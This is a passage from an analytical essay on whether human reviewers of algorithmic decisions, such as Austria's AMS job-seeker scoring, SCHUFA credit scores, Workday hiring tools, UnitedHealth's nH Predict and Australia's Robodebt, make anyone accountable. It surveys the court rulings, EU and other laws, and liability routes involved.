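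Johannes Kopf, the head of Austria's public employment service (Arbeitsmarktservice, or AMS), used the same argument to defend a model that sorted job-seekers. He said that Article 22 prohibits only "purely automated" decisions, according to Digital Watch's *Discriminatory employment algorithm towards women and disabled*. Palmiotto argues that such legal definitions miss the many systems that assist human decision-makers without replacing them.

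In joint guidelines, which AP's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data. But if a clerk spends five minutes on each file, her involvement isn't fabricated, even if she nearly always follows the score.

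### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies banks with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA would not disclose how it had weighted the data because it regarded the weighting as a trade secret. It also maintained that the lender had made the decision.

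On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case (C-634/21) that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

The Court wanted to close a gap, according to its reasoning, which Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), quoted at length two weeks later. If only the bank had made a decision, the applicant could demand the logic behind the score only from the bank, and banks generally don't have it. When the score itself counts as a decision, SCHUFA has to explain it, because SCHUFA knows how it works.

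Under the ruling, a national law that permits automated decisions must also require the organisation to use appropriate statistical methods, keep errors to a minimum and prevent discrimination. These obligations fall on whoever designs and runs the scoring, since an official who approves outputs one at a time cannot meet them.

The ruling does not cover some design choices. The Court did not consider whether repayment was the right thing to predict, and a bank that buys the score can still choose its own cut-off.

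### What an explanation has to contain

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on how much people can find out about automated decisions, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check found that she could not afford it. The Datenschutzbehörde's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026) lists the judgment among the year's important ones.

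The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complicated formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

Suppose an agency tells a customer that she would have passed if she had moved house two times in the past five years instead of four. She knows that moving counted against her, and roughly how much, and she can check whether the agency has her addresses right. She still doesn't know why anyone thought moving house was a fair sign of unreliability, or who set the passing score.

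Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) has since limited who can claim an explanation. In April 2019 a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score. The company could automatically refuse to let customers with poor scores pay by invoice or in instalments. A lower court held that the credit agency owed the man an explanation because firms relied on its scores. In June 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had actually made an automated decision about him. The Supreme Administrative Court had already held in December 2025 that the mere possibility of such a decision was not enough.

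A customer who doesn't see "pay by invoice" at the checkout may have no idea that a score was responsible. It is reasonable to require an explanation only when there has been a decision, but this customer may need information from the agency to show that there was one, and therefore that he has a right to information.

### How Austria sorted its job-seekers

AMS began work on its model in 2016, tested it from late 2018, and planned to make all its counsellors use it from January 2021. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, reconstructed the model's design from official documents and papers by Synthesis, the company that built the model.

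The court records list ten categories of data: age group, sex, citizenship group, education, health impairment, care responsibilities, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market and time registered with AMS. Allhutter and colleagues list only the first nine as variables, because the time registered determined which of the model's 96 versions applied.

Each version calculated a probability of finding work:

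probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …))

Each *x* is 1 if a description fits the person and 0 if it doesn't, and each *b* is a weight estimated from what happened to earlier job-seekers. Two of these probabilities determined a person's group.

| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High prospects | More than a 66% chance of at least 90 days' unsubsidised work within 7 months | Less, because AMS expected them to find work anyway |
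| Medium prospects | Everyone else | The most |
| Low prospects | Less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days' unsubsidised work within 24 months | An outside advice service and most ordinary programmes, but no expensive specialist training |

In a version of the model that Synthesis published, being a woman had a weight of −0.14, and care responsibilities counted only for women. AMS replied that the model showed the "harsh reality" of the labour market, and that in its data caring had little effect on men's prospects.

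Suppose the weight of −0.14 applied to both probabilities. If a man had a 67% chance of finding work in the short term, a woman with the same record would have a 64% chance. He would be in the high group and she would be in the medium group, where she would get more help. But if his long-term chance was 27%, hers would be 24%, and she would move into the low group and lose access to the expensive courses. Whether the weight helped or harmed a woman would depend on where somebody had set the cut-offs.

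Austria's ombudsman board criticised AMS for not publishing its reasons for choosing the periods of 7 and 24 months. Synthesis wrote that it had set the cut-offs to maximise the combined share of successes and failures that the model predicted correctly. AMS later said instead that it had deliberately chosen cut-offs that concentrated mistakes in the medium group, so that fewer people would wrongly lose support. By that account, AMS, rather than the counsellors, decided whom to protect from error.

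AMS's December 2019 script for answering clients' questions, *Arbeitsmarktchancen*, has the counsellor explain that her own assessment always counts for more than the computer's and that she can record a different group. She can also name the two factors that affected the result most, but she cannot change the calculation. AMS still expected her to defend the design. If a client objects that the system discriminates against women, older people or disabled people, the scripted answer is that the labour market discriminates and the model only reflects it.

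Allhutter and colleagues found that Synthesis described the model as a mere "second opinion" fairly late, in its second paper, after several public bodies had made inquiries. They argue that this description let AMS avoid the GDPR's safeguards for automated decisions. Drawing on an earlier legal analysis, they say it also let AMS use characteristics such as sex without breaching equal treatment law.

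### Four rulings about the same counsellors

Whether the counsellors' final say was enough took Austria's authorities five years to settle.

| Date | Who ruled | Did the counsellors' final say keep the model outside Article 22? |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Data protection authority | No |
| December 2020 | Federal Administrative Court | Yes |
| December 2023 | Supreme Administrative Court | Not by itself |
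| September 2025 | Federal Administrative Court | Yes, given how AMS had arranged their work |

The data protection authority banned the model from January 2021 unless AMS had a proper legal basis by then. It considered the employment service law too general to permit profiling that created new information about people. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had likewise objected that parliament left too much out of the Polish statute. The Austrian authority also found a breach of Article 22. AMS's internal guidelines gave counsellors the final decision, but the authority thought that the guidelines did not bind AMS and that some decisions might still rest on the score alone.

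The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban four months later. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention. The authority had warned that short appointments would lead counsellors to adopt the score routinely. The court replied that this concerned how AMS supervised its staff, which was not part of the case.

The Supreme Administrative Court waited for the SCHUFA judgment before ruling on the authority's appeal. It agreed that the employment service law allowed AMS to use the data. But it held that the counsellors' final say was not enough to make the model lawful, because the banks in the SCHUFA case had the final say too. AMS's training and guidelines might show that a decision did not rest *solely* on the score, but the score could still mostly determine it. If so, the model would be unlawful unless a law specifically permitted it, and the employment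 service law did not.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not decide whether the score had that much influence. It sent the case back to the lower court, which had not established what other factors counsellors considered or how much those factors counted.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS a second time. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that it relied on these safeguards:

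- Counsellors always interviewed job-seekers before assessing their prospects.
- AMS trained them to consider what the model left out, such as motivation, debts, housing and the details of someone's qualifications.
- They were allowed, and in some cases obliged, to depart from the computed result.
- The software could not overwrite their corrections.
- AMS monitored how often they made changes, so that it could step in if someone accepted every result.
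- They could see an explanation of each result and ask a specialist in their regional office to check one that looked wrong.
- They had to record a client's disagreement, and each office had an ombudsperson for complaints.

The authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations without using their discretion. The court found no sign that counsellors would treat the score as decisive, given AMS's clear guidelines and controls.

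### Was the court right?

The Austrian safeguards were much better than the Polish ones. The Polish software discouraged counsellors from changing a profile, whereas Austria's AMS planned to look for counsellors who never changed anything. A court can reasonably give an organisation some credit for planning such a check.

But the court answered the authority's objection about how people behave mostly by pointing to what AMS had told them to do. Training people and permitting them to disagree don't guarantee that they will. In the European Commission's hiring and lending study, permission alone did little.

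The override rate cannot show whether a decision draws strongly on a score, because that depends on what the person would have decided without the score. Suppose the model puts 200 people in the low group and counsellors confirm 190 of them, an override rate of 5%. If the counsellors would have put 188 of those 190 there without seeing any score, the model made almost no difference. If they would have put only 120 there, the model changed the result for 70 people, although the override rate is still 5%.

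AMS could have found out by hiding the score from randomly chosen counsellors and comparing their decisions with those of the others. The pilot ran for nearly two years, long enough for such a test.

VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the ban forced AMS to delete the model and all its data in autumn 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million. Kopf complained, with some justification, that it had taken five years to establish that AMS had acted lawfully. He said that AMS would not revive the model and would probably use AI today instead of regression. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) says that the ruling supports the tool's continued use, although AMS had already deleted it. The authority could not bring an ordinary appeal, but an extraordinary one was possible.

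Even if the court was right that the counsellors made real decisions, they decided only which group each person belonged in. A counsellor who thought a client had better prospects than the model predicted could move him from the low group to the medium one, but she could not decide that people with poor prospects should also get the expensive courses, or that a subsidised job should count as success. AMS had settled those questions before the first interview, and the court could reach its finding without asking whether AMS had settled them well.

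### What the current tests cover

The Dutch authority's draft guidance, published for consultation in March 2025, contains an unusually detailed test of human involvement. It covers whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, whether they can correct or disregard its data, and on what basis they may overrule it. It also covers workload, training and the order in which a screen presents the facts.

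AP gives the example of software that rates a job applicant's leadership 9 out of 10 from the style of a cover letter. An interviewer who found the applicant a poor leader may start to doubt herself, because her impression is harder to justify than a number. In another example, an insurance intermediary tells both the algorithm's designers and the reviewers not to favour policyholders too often. The reviewers work under the same instruction as the designers, so their review adds no protection.

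The guidance explicitly does not cover whether an algorithm is appropriate for a task or whether the data are suitable. It warns that focusing on the reviewer may hide a larger problem, such as a decision that is unethical however carefully someone reviews it.

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. This wording could matter for the hiring practices that the ICO described, since a manager who never opens an application seems to play no meaningful part in rejecting it. But the Act allows most solely automated decisions, as long as people can get information, make their case, reach a human and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data,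 such as health records.

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making tools in September 2025, and businesses that already use such tools must comply by January 2027. Under the rules, human involvement means that a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The doctors who used the American care-management tool might well have met this standard, yet their reviews did little to offset the choice to predict cost instead of illness.

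| Test | What it asks about the final step | What it covers before that |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA judgment | Does the person deciding draw strongly on the score? | How the score is calculated and explained |
| Dutch draft guidance | Can the reviewer reach a different result, and does she have the means to? | The screen, workload, training and monitoring, but not whether the algorithm suits the task |
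| British Act | Is anyone meaningfully involved in taking the decision? | The extent of profiling, but not its quality |
| California's rules | Can the person interpret, review and change the result? | Nothing in this test, though a separate risk assessment covers the tool's logic and assumptions |
| Austrian ruling of 2025 | Did the counsellors make real decisions? | Training and controls, but not the groups or cut-offs |

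The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 warning against making reviewers scapegoats for design problems comes closer to addressing the system's design. But it is only advice, and ignoring it does not make a human decision count as automated in law.

There are good reasons to concentrate on the final step. Someone who has lost a benefit wants to reach a person who can restore it, and a rule that covered every calculation behind a decision would apply to many ordinary spreadsheets. But Article 22 has the odd effect that the better an organisation's reviewers are, the less it has to explain about the score. This is reasonable only when a reviewer can make up for the model's faults, as when an Austrian counsellor learns that a client has a qualification that the model's three education levels don't distinguish. The counsellor cannot make up for a fault in the target or the cut-off, because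 she cannot change either.

Other parts of the law partly compensate for this. The GDPR requires an impact assessment for systematic and extensive profiling that leads to serious decisions, even if a person makes them, and the EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems.

The rules may change again under a European Commission proposal of November 2025 to amend the GDPR, described in the Datenschutzbehörde's *Newsletter Nr. 3/2025* (2025). A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. This would make full automation easier to justify and give companies less reason to add an approver just for show. But if a company added one anyway, and her part counted as meaningful, a customer she refused would still have less right to an explanation than one refused by software alone.

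## Who answers for the harm in court and before inquiries

An explanation may help someone challenge a refusal, but they can be compensated for the job, treatment or home they lost in the meantime only if somebody is liable. That could be the approver, the organisation that deployed the system, the vendor that built it or the policymakers who ordered it. European law tries to assign duties in advance. American courts are deciding liability case by case, and Australia needed a public inquiry to find out who was responsible for a single calculation rule.

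### How the AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, public benefits and credit scoring. The provider defines a system's intended purpose, the use it is built and sold for. The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

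The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose human overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the regulator.

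Article 14 gives overseers power over outputs, but not over the target variable or the cut-off. A recruiter who notices that the software keeps rejecting people with career breaks needs her employer to report the pattern and the provider to act on it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. An employer that used a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could meet the last condition, and would then have a provider's duties for a model whose workings it cannot see.

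The July 2026 amendments in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) specify what help the original provider owes in such a case. It must provide adequate documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, or it can face a fine. But it owes none of this if it clearly stated that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could put that statement in its terms of use, and the employer would then have to meet its duties without this help.

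Cut-offs are a harder case. Suppose a vendor sells a hiring tool with an adjustable pass mark, and an employer moves it from 60 to 80. The employer has made one of the most important design choices, but the change may not count as a substantial modification, because the vendor planned for it. The EU's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on substantial modifications in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE.

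The same amendments postponed all these duties, partly because technical standards were late. The duties apply to hiring, benefits, credit and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. They apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore install a hiring tool in November 2027 and remain exempt indefinitely, as long as the tool's design does not change significantly.

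Regulators enforce the Act, mainly through fines. It gives an injured person no claim for damages.

### Claims over defective software

Someone who wants compensation needs a different law. From 9 December 2026, one option is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It extends to AI and other software and covers psychological harm, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If a defect or its effect is excessively difficult to prove, a court may accept that it was likely, according to EUbusiness.

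The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. These are the harms people most often suffer when a system wrongly deprives them of a benefit, a job or a loan.

A patient sent home with a heart attack because of faulty triage software would have a fairly clear case, but the care worker in the invented housing case would not, because her loss was financial. If the ordeal made her clinically depressed, she could try to claim against the vendor, but a court would have to accept that a tool for scoring benefit claims can be unsafe in the directive's sense. The official's signature would not necessarily protect the vendor, since a manufacturer's liability is not reduced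 merely because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. The ministry would not be liable under this directive unless it had built the tool or substantially modified it.

The directive covers only products that reach the market or enter use from 9 December, and each country has to write it into national law. Baird (2026), a lawyer who follows the subject, reports that with less than four months to go, three of the 27 member states had passed their laws and twelve more had drafted them. Claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait, because a directive does not normally bind private companies until it is written into national law.

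A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who claim that somebody was at fault for damage from AI. It contained common rules on disclosing information and on the burden of proof in such claims, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. That left such claims to member states' differing laws. A rejected job applicant can still sue under equality law or seek compensation under the GDPR for breaches of data protection law, but in either case she may struggle to find out who chose the variable that counted against her.

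### Can a software vendor be the employer's agent?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants through Workday's software. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts from the court papers that every company rejected him, often within minutes and frequently before anyone had opened his file. In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers. He alleges that its tools disadvantage applicants because of their race, age or disability.

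American laws against job discrimination mainly bind employers, but they also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the case against Workday could go ahead on that basis. She found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional functions of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, and she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. The remaining claim is mostly one of disparate impact, meaning that an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others without a good enough reason.

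In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of a group that may include millions of applicants, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports. Her approval was conditional, so she can reconsider it once there is more evidence.

In the latest major ruling, on 22 June 2026, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that California's anti-discrimination law should not cover jobs and applicants in other states. She did so because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran the tools at its Californian headquarters, according to lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. If that reasoning holds, the law of the place where a vendor makes its design choices could protect people wherever they apply. She also allowed a claim that the software uses "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which may reveal an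 illness or disability, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

Lin has not ruled on whether the tools disadvantaged anyone or whether Workday acted as the employers' agent. Whether the federal age law protects job applicants from disparate impact is also disputed. Workday argues that it does not, according to HR Dive, and two federal appeals courts have read the law that way in other cases. The federal equal employment agency supported Mobley early on, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop using disparate impact in its own enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

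Workday denies the claims. A spokesperson says in ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process", that the tools consider only qualifications, and that human oversight is at their core.

This defence matters because the agent theory depends on delegation. If the evidence shows that recruiters read the applications and decided for themselves, Workday will look much less like an agent. Applicants would then have to sue each employer separately, and each employer can see only its own rejections. If recruiters never opened the low-scoring files, as the ICO suspected of some British managers, Workday will find it harder to argue that its customers were in control. Even then, the employers would still be exposed to liability, since someone who delegates a task to an agent usually remains responsible for it.

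### A prediction of how long patients should stay

UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, makes a similar argument about doctors. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and another family sued UnitedHealth in November 2023.

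The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool from the insurer's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. The target variable is apparently based on how long similar patients stayed, a proxy for how long this patient needs to stay.

According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, written by a critic of insurers, internal documents show that in 2023 naviHealth aimed to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, a prediction of 20 days would leave about five hours of leeway, but there would be more if staff only had to meet the target on average.

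The complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and we wouldn't know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. News stories often report the 90% figure as the tool's error rate, but people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate may be much lower. Federal investigators found a similar reversal rate on appeal, with insurers reversing 97% of the appealed denials of nursing-home stays that naviHealth had processed.

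UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide for carers and families and is "not used to make coverage determinations", according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The company says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

The judge dismissed part of the case but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. According to DistilINFO, he also excused the families from completing the insurer's appeals process before suing, because he considered it futile.

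According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025), the insurer then asked the court to begin with one "threshold" question, whether the company had used nH Predict "in place of physician medical directors" to refuse these particular patients. The court declined to split the case this way. That was sensible, because the answer could be no even if the tool had largely determined the result. A doctor might have signed every denial while the staff who prepared the files were under pressure to match the prediction. The EU's Court of Justice saw the same difficulty in the SCHUFA case, where banks formally made the decision but nearly always followed the score.

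In March 2026 the court ordered the insurer to hand over documents in six of the seven categories the families had requested, at least in part. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that these include internal records on whether the tool was designed to override doctors' judgement. In May the court postponed the deadlines for deciding whether the families may represent other patients. By August the two sides were disputing a late defence to the claim that customers had overpaid for their insurance, as the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows. Nobody has yet ruled on whether nH Predict or the doctors made the decisions.

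Other insurers face similar suits. Humana used the same tool, and in October 2026 Cigna patients asked a California court to approve a class of three million people in a suit over the company's automated denials (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

### Averaging a year's income

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and had little or no human review. Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, and their payments depend on it. The scheme took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year, and treated any difference from what they had reported as a possible overpayment.

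For a person with an annual income of *Y*, who spent *n* fortnights on benefit, the calculated debt was roughly

debt = benefit paid − *n* × *B*(*Y*/26)

where *B*(*y*) is the benefit due to someone who earns *y* in a fortnight. This is right if she earned the same amount every fortnight. It can go badly wrong if her income varied.

Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (the figures are invented). A woman works for half the year at A$1,600 a fortnight and claims nothing. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work and correctly claims the full benefit.

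| While she was on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$800 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$150 |
| Benefit due in total | A$6,500 | A$1,950 |
| Debt | None | A$4,550 |

*Отчет Королевской комиссии по схеме Robodebt*, a Russian-language report by the Australian broadcaster SBS, describes a widow with three children who received a demand for A$3,000. She sought help from a legal centre, gave up because of the waiting list, and borrowed money to pay. A human sign-off would not have helped her much if the official had seen only the averaged figure. The official needed her payslips, but the scheme largely left people who received the letters to prove the figure wrong.

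The scheme affected more than 440,000 people. A court found it unlawful in 2019, and in 2020 the government settled a class action, agreeing to pay A$112 million in compensation on top of refunding or cancelling A$1.76 billion in debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to a court's approval, after the public inquiry found new evidence. That brought the total to about A$2.4 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*, compared with the A$1.7 billion the scheme was supposed to recover.

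The inquiry was a royal commission, which can compel witnesses to appear and hand over documents. A new government set it up in August 2022. Over nine weeks of hearings, the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, questioned two former prime ministers, Malcolm Turnbull and Scott Morrison, as well as other former ministers and senior officials. In her report of July 2023, she called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", linked it to at least three suicides and made 57 recommendations.

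Holmes traced the averaging rule to a proposal that Morrison, then social services minister, took to cabinet in 2015. Lawyers at his department had advised in 2014 that the method did not fit the existing legislation, but cabinet did not hear this. Holmes criticised Morrison for failing to make sure the proposal was lawful. In a sealed section of her report, she referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC).

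The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first declined to investigate six robodebt bureaucrats. It said that the royal commission had already explored their conduct and that the NACC could not impose sanctions, Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. The NACC later reversed that decision and published its findings in March 2026. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

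Both findings were about misleading other officials. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, misled the Department of Social Services during the preparation of the 2015 cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, misled the national ombudsman during an investigation in 2017. In her statement *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney names both officials and says they acted intentionally.

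The NACC cleared Morrison and attributed his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. It did not refer anyone for criminal charges. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026) reports that this disappointed a woman from whose bank account the scheme had taken A$11,500. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) quotes the Greens as saying that the scheme's political and bureaucratic architects had "walked away scot-free".

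The NACC's result is partly defensible, because corruption is a serious charge and a minister who believes bad advice may be careless without being corrupt. But the two officials faced corruption findings for what they told others, and nobody faced one for choosing to average people's incomes. If everyone had been open about the bad rule, the NACC might have found nothing against anyone.

### Whom each route reaches

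Harm from the same kind of system can lead to quite different defendants, depending on the law someone uses.

| Route | Whom it reaches | What has to be shown | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Provider and deployer | A breach of their duties | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Vendor, or a deployer that substantially modified the product | A defect that caused injury or certain other damage | Covers products from 9 December 2026 |
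| *Mobley v. Workday* | Vendor | Unjustified harm to a protected group, and that the vendor acted as an agent | No ruling on the merits |
| nH Predict suit | Deployer, whose subsidiary built the tool | A breach of the insurance agreement | No ruling on the merits |
| Humanities grants case | Government as deployer | Breaches of the Constitution and lack of legal power | Judge ruled the cancellations unlawful |
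| Robodebt class action | Government as deployer | Unlawful debts | Settled in 2020 and 2025 |
| Royal commission and NACC | Ministers and senior officials | What each person knew, did and told others | Two corruption findings, no criminal referrals |

The second column lists no approvers. None of these routes was aimed at the recruiters, doctors or clerks who handled individual cases, so none of these people became a moral crumple zone, at least in court. Employers can still discipline their staff, and that rarely becomes public.

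In these lawsuits, the people who approved the AI's output matter mainly to the defence. If Workday's customers really made the decisions, liability moves from the vendor to them, and the claimants could sue them instead. UnitedHealth's doctors were acting for the insurer, so showing that they really made the decisions would not move liability to anyone else. It would greatly weaken the families' claim that the insurer broke its agreement, and could leave them with nobody to sue.

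Only one of these routes reached individuals, and it produced no money. Australian taxpayers paid for Robodebt, while the two officials the NACC named have not had to pay the victims anything. This is partly deliberate, because few officials could pay A$2.4 billion, and the threat of personal ruin would make people reluctant to take the job. But a department has less reason to be careful than a company does, because it pays from public funds rather than its own money.

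Only the royal commission traced the rule back to the people who proposed it, and it had advantages that are hard to repeat. The rule could be stated in one sentence, hundreds of thousands of people had received the same kind of letter, and a change of government brought in ministers who wanted the answer. A court in a private lawsuit usually stops once it has decided whether the defendant broke the law. The families suing UnitedHealth waited more than two years for a court to order the insurer to produce documents that might show how it meant its tool to work.

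## Ways to make the design choices someone's responsibility

Catherine Holmes needed the powers of a royal commission to find out who had proposed income averaging in Australia and what the lawyers had said about it. If the government had published the rule, the legal advice and the name of the person in charge before it sent the first letter, people could have asked the same questions in 2015. Several scholars and governments have proposed duties to publish this kind of information, and some cities have tried them.

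### Why Green would stop relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance and other official documents that call for human oversight of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

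Green's first criticism is that people can't do what these policies ask. He relies on experiments much like those on hiring and lending, and mentions the Allegheny County call screeners as an exception. He adds that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one. This argument is weaker when the reviewer has information the model lacks, as the call screeners did. The usual remedies are also disappointing. In studies Green cites, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation bias without removing it.

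Green also argues that requiring a reviewer makes a bad system look safe and shifts the blame to people lower down. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If a score is never allowed to change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to judges, and if it is allowed to, the court should have decided whether it was good enough.

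In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The system's vendors blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

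Better review would not fully answer this criticism. If reviewers caught every false match, it would be harder to argue that the police shouldn't have facial recognition at all.

### Approval before use

Green would make agencies justify a high-stakes algorithm before they use it. The agency would write a report, first checking that the algorithm isn't of a kind that should be banned, then considering how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm, in his sense, has passed open and rigorous tests and predicts something the agency can measure validly. The American care-management tool would have had trouble with the last requirement, because it used cost to measure need.

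| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly people, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly the algorithm | Mostly people, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

If people are going to work with the algorithm, the agency must also test whether they can. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then experiments with the officials who will use the algorithm, and continued monitoring after launch. None of the policies he surveyed required such tests before launch.

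The agency would then publish its report, and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved it. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The council decides after a public report and a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the US process for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains its final choice in light of them.

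If something later went wrong, people could ask why the agency had adopted the system, as well as whether a clerk had checked its output carefully enough. But this process would be slow and expensive. A small town could hardly run two rounds of experiments for every tool, and it is unclear whether they would have to be repeated after a model was retrained. Meanwhile, the agency would keep using the old procedure, which might be worse than the new system.

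A council that receives long technical reports every month might also come to approve them routinely, much as Polish counsellors accepted profiles. Green concedes that getting the public properly involved is still an open problem. Even a careful vote may not protect people on benefits if most voters want tougher checks on them.

### Planning for overseers who fail

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) agrees with Green that agencies should justify their systems and test their overseers, but warns that a written justification can create an illusion of certainty. Testers can count injuries, but they can measure whether overseers protect fairness only after somebody decides what counts as fair.

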